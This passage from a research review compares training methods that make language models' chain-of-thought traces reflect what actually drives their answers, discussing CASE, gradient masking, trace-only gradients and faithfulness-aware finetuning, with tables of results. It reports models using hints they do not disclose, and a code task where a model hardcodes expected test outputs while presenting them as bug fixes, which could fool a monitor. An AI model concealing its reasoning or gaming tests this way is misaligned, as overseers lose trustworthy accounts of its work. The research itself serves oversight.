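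CASE also doesn't train the model to disclose a hint. In the biased dataset, the trace never mentions the professor, and the loss covers only the answer. The trained model could read the professor's opinion, write an argument for 10:55 that doesn't mention it, and then faithfully follow that argument.

### The attention block

Training encourages the model to use the trace, but the model can still take the shortcut of answering directly from the question. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore block this shortcut when the model answers. The model writes its trace with full access to the question, but its answer tokens can attend to the trace and the answer options but not to the question. True/false questions need an exception, because the model may be unable to judge a statement that its answer tokens can't attend to. For these, CASE blocks only 80% of the question's tokens.

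Even with the block, information from the question can reach the answer indirectly. The model still has access to the question when it processes the trace, so its internal activity at each trace token can carry information that the words don't express. A hint could reach the answer this way without appearing in the trace. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to remove the direct path.

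A stricter method is to delete the question and have the model answer from the text of the trace and the options. When the researchers tried this, accuracy on the two ARC sets of science questions fell by 0.6 and 1.2 points. More surprisingly, the overall faithfulness score fell from 0.646 to 0.374 on the easier set and from 0.650 to 0.444 on the harder one. Deleting the question should make the answer depend more on the trace, so either the tests or the way the researchers deleted the question must be misleading.

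### What CASE achieved

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested three models on 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their overall faithfulness score combines four tests of dependence:

- the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace
- the AOC for early answering
- the share of answers that change when a counterfactual trace replaces the original
- the share of answers that stay the same when the question changes but the trace doesn't

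The score is the fourth root of the product of these numbers. Each cell below gives the result before and after CASE:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.2 → 94.4% | 0.17 → 0.65 | 96.4 → 96.6% | 0.28 → 0.64 | 85.6 → 87.4% | 0.40 → 0.67 |
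| ARC-Challenge | 86.2 → 86.8% | 0.30 → 0.65 | 91.8 → 90.8% | 0.33 → 0.61 | 72.8 → 74.8% | 0.47 → 0.69 |
| StrategyQA (true/false) | 60.8 → 76.6% | 0.54 → 0.72 | 74.0 → 78.2% | 0.60 → 0.70 | 60.8 → 62.8% | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| LogiQA | 45.0 → 52.8% | 0.56 → 0.70 | 52.0 → 54.6% | 0.54 → 0.71 | 26.0 → 42.8% | 0.69 → 0.76 |

Faithfulness rose in all 12 cases and accuracy in 11. With 500 questions, a difference of 2 or 3 points can easily be due to chance. Llama's gains on StrategyQA and LogiQA and the DeepSeek model's gain on LogiQA are too large for that. The DeepSeek model started at 26%, about what guessing would give, so it may have learned the expected answer format as well as better reasoning.

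The researchers also compared CASE with three other finetuning methods, including the training on faithful traces from *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. CASE always had the highest overall faithfulness score, on average 37% above the best rival. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, almost the same as the 74.8% for the best rival in each case.

Their ablations test the training and the attention block separately. Averaged over the 12 cases, the results are:

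| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed by dots | Early-answering AOC | Answers changed by a counterfactual trace | Answers changed by a new question (lower is better) | Overall faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.3% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Training only | 74.9% | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Block only | 69.4% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Both | 74.9% | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

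All of the gain in accuracy comes from the training, while most of the gain in faithfulness comes from the block. On its own, the block lowered accuracy by about a point on average, but the DeepSeek model lost 4.8 points on ARC-Easy and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge. Adding the training more than made up for this.

Much of the faithfulness gain follows from the design of the tests. If the model can't consult the question and its trace is replaced with dots, it has little information to answer with, so its answer will often change regardless of how it normally reasons. The same applies to early-answering tests when the trace is cut near the start. These scores confirm that the block works, but they don't show that the trace explains the answer any better than before.

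Some scores also seem to come from broken replies. On StrategyQA, replacing the trace with dots changed 99.8% of Qwen3's answers under CASE, although random guessing between true and false would change only half. Most likely, the model often gave no readable answer and the test counted this as a change. Untrained Qwen3 has a similar problem on ARC-Easy. Its early-answering AOC of 0.021 means it nearly always gave the same answer with little or no trace, yet dots changed its answer 54% of the time. The dots probably disrupted the model's output rather than removing reasoning it needed.

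The training-only row is the most relevant to REMUL, because it shows what the losses do without the block. The model followed counterfactual traces more often, but it had been trained on traces from the same source, written with the same prompt. The test with a new question is better evidence, since the training data didn't include questions of that kind. The share of changed answers fell from 0.32 to 0.17, which suggests that trace-consistent targets weaken the shortcut. However, early answering didn't improve.

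The experiments don't show that the answer-only losses caused the higher accuracy, because training on the standard dataset also taught the model to imitate correct traces from a stronger model, and the ablations don't separate the four datasets. Most of the accuracy gain disappeared on new data. In six tests on a dataset other than the one used in training, accuracy rose by 3.8 points once and fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points in the other five. Faithfulness scores stayed high, as expected when the same attention block applies to every dataset.

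### Changing the update instead of the loss

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley keep the task reward and change how GRPO turns it into new weights. The model generates its outputs in the usual way, and only the update differs. They tried four versions:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update. The model can still use the prompt when it answers, unlike under CASE's block.
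- The *gradient mask* leaves that attention in place but stops the update from strengthening it.
- *Trace-only gradients* let only activity at trace tokens contribute directly to the weight update. In the single-layer example above, this would drop the term *g* × *a*ᵀ that came from the answer token.
- *FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model with the disturbance in place. If the gradient for three components is (0.3, −2, 0.01) and the chosen size is 0.05, the disturbance is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). A model that relies on fragile details of the prompt will do worse under it.

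Masked supervised finetuning computes the loss only on the answer tokens, but the update can still come through activations anywhere in the text. With trace-only gradients, the update comes only through activations in the trace, which favours improvements in how the model represents and uses its trace.

The researchers tested these methods on three tasks:

| Task and model | Task performance | What appeared in the trace |
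|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with hints (Gemma3-1B) | About 75% for ordinary GRPO and most of the interventions | All four interventions made the hint's value appear much more often |
| Code repair with a loophole (Gemma3-4B) | Nearly 100% of visible tests and about 32% of hidden ones, whatever the method | The cheat almost never appeared with ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask, but appeared much more often with the other three |
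| Mathematics without hints in training (Qwen2.5-7B) | Trace-only gradients matched ordinary GRPO | When the model followed a wrong hint added later, about 90% of traces reflected it at least implicitly with trace-only gradients, while ordinary GRPO's share fell during training |

In the arithmetic experiment, a higher rate of hint mentions may reflect more written calculation rather than more disclosure, because a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hint's value. Since 75% of the hints were correct, a model that always worked out the right answer in its trace would write that value at least 75% of the time without using the hint. More written calculation would still be an improvement, and the model trained with trace-only gradients was also much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

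A second test avoids this ambiguity. The researchers changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. The score is the trace shift minus the prompt shift, divided by their sum. For example, a trace shift of 0.6 and a prompt shift of 0.2 give 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative, which means the prompt's influence grew relative to the trace's. With the two masks and with trace-only gradients, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently.

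In the code task, the model could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. None of the methods prevented this, but three of them often made the table appear in the trace as well as in the final program. In the printed example, the surrounding text still describes bugs such as failing to handle an empty list, and presents the table as a corrected version. A monitor that reads the code would catch the cheat, but it might miss it if it relied on the description.

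The mathematics task provides the best evidence on accuracy because it had no loophole in training. In that task, trace-only gradients didn't reduce accuracy on questions without hints, but they also didn't make the model more resistant to wrong hints. The researchers tested only this intervention on the task because the two masks require storing full attention tables, which have 100 million entries per attention head for a 10,000-token response.

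Jia, Benton and Easley also developed a score that doesn't require a hint. It measures how sensitive the answer's loss is to each token, then calculates the prompt's and the trace's shares of the total. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer itself, the shares are 20% for the prompt and 60% for the trace. Trace-only gradients generally moved sensitivity from the prompt to the trace. But the behavioural results are more convincing, because the researchers validated the score by checking that it ranked two models in the same order as four AI judges did, and a meaningless score would have an even chance of passing that check.

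These methods don't change the reward, so a developer could combine them with REMUL's matching reward. A developer could also add the gradient mask to masked supervised finetuning. Finetuning could then still raise the probability of the right answer, but not by directly strengthening the attention from answer to prompt. The mask's failure in the code task is a reason to test this combination before relying on it.

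### Finetuning on steps that follow from their premises

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, start from rejection-sampling finetuning, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on those with correct answers. This is ordinary SFT on both trace and answer. They add a loss term meant to make the trace more faithful.

A strong language model first maps each trace, recording which earlier steps every step needs. The training then uses two probabilities for each step. One is conditional on the prompt and the whole trace so far, and the other is conditional on the prompt and only the steps that the map marks as necessary. The objective is

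(1 − α) × log (probability given everything) + α × log (probability given only the necessary steps),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and a step has a probability of 0.8 given everything but only 0.4 given its necessary premises, the loss is 0.29. Raising the second probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22. The model thus learns to make each step predictable from the reasoning that is supposed to justify it.

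Liu and colleagues measure *unfaithfulness* as the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that goes beyond the necessary ones. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, with standard errors for unfaithfulness:

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH unfaithfulness | Omni-MATH-2 accuracy | Omni-MATH-2 unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 17.3% ± 0.6 | 34.3% | 22.1% ± 0.7 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 78.2% | 19.8% ± 0.7 | 35.9% | 22.1% ± 0.7 |
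| With the faithfulness term | 78.5% | 19.7% ± 0.6 | 35.9% | 21.8% ± 0.6 |
| With the faithfulness term and unneeded steps removed | 78.8% | 18.3% ± 0.6 | 35.9% | 20.9% ± 0.8 |

The faithfulness term did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered unfaithfulness by only 0.1 and 0.3 points compared with ordinary finetuning, less than half a standard error in both cases. Removing steps that don't lead to the answer before training helped more, though on MATH the model was still slightly less faithful by this measure than before any training. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement from the faithfulness term as relatively modest.

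The ordinary finetuning row is relevant to REMUL because that paper didn't test SFT on the trace and answer together. On MATH, this training raised accuracy by 2.5 points and unfaithfulness by about as much. On Omni-MATH-2, it raised accuracy but not unfaithfulness. The results give some support to the idea that leaving the trace out of the loss could protect faithfulness, but the models, tasks and measures all differ from REMUL's.

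The faithfulness term also does not block the shortcut. The prompt remains visible in both probabilities, so a hint in it can determine the answer without counting as an unnecessary earlier step. In a separate experiment, however, Liu and colleagues' measure of unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH when they gave Qwen3-30B an expert's endorsement of its original answer and told it not to mention the endorsement. Their training data contained no such hints.

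Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across existing models, so by this measure, more accurate responses aren't generally less faithful.

### How the methods compare

The accuracy figures below have different starting points, so they can't rank the methods against each other:

| Method | What it changes | Effect on accuracy | Main weakness for faithfulness |
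|---|---|---|---|
| REMUL's second stage | Which tokens count in the loss | Up 5.0 points for Qwen3-14B from the first stage | The target may contradict the trace |
| CASE | Training data, tokens in the loss, and attention when answering | Up 4.6 points on average from the untrained models | Hints can pass through the model's internal activity at trace tokens |
| Update mask | Attention during the update | Little change from ordinary GRPO | Impractical for long traces |
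| Gradient mask | Gradient through attention to the prompt | Little change from ordinary GRPO | Didn't expose cheating in code |
| Trace-only gradients | Which tokens' activity shapes the update | No loss on ordinary mathematics | The model still follows wrong hints |
| FACT | The prompt's internal representation during the update | Little change from ordinary GRPO | Less consistent in the test that altered hints |
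| Faithfulness-aware finetuning | An added term in the loss | Up 0.3 and 0 points from ordinary finetuning | Gain within the margin of error, and the shortcut stays open |

Of the alternatives, trace-only gradients have the clearest evidence of improving disclosure without reducing accuracy, because the comparison used the same model, reward and training data. CASE more forcefully changes how the model reaches its answer, but its accuracy gain depends on traces from a stronger model.

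None of these papers compares its method with REMUL, and Sivakumaran and colleagues don't use any of these methods as baselines. A direct test could train Qwen3-14B with the matching reward, then train three copies of the result: one with masked finetuning, one with masked finetuning and the gradient mask, and one with CASE's training. All three copies would need to be trained on the same questions, and CASE's attention block would need a separate comparison. The evaluation should include hints that the model has to disclose, because the dots and early-answering tests would favour any method that blocks the question.
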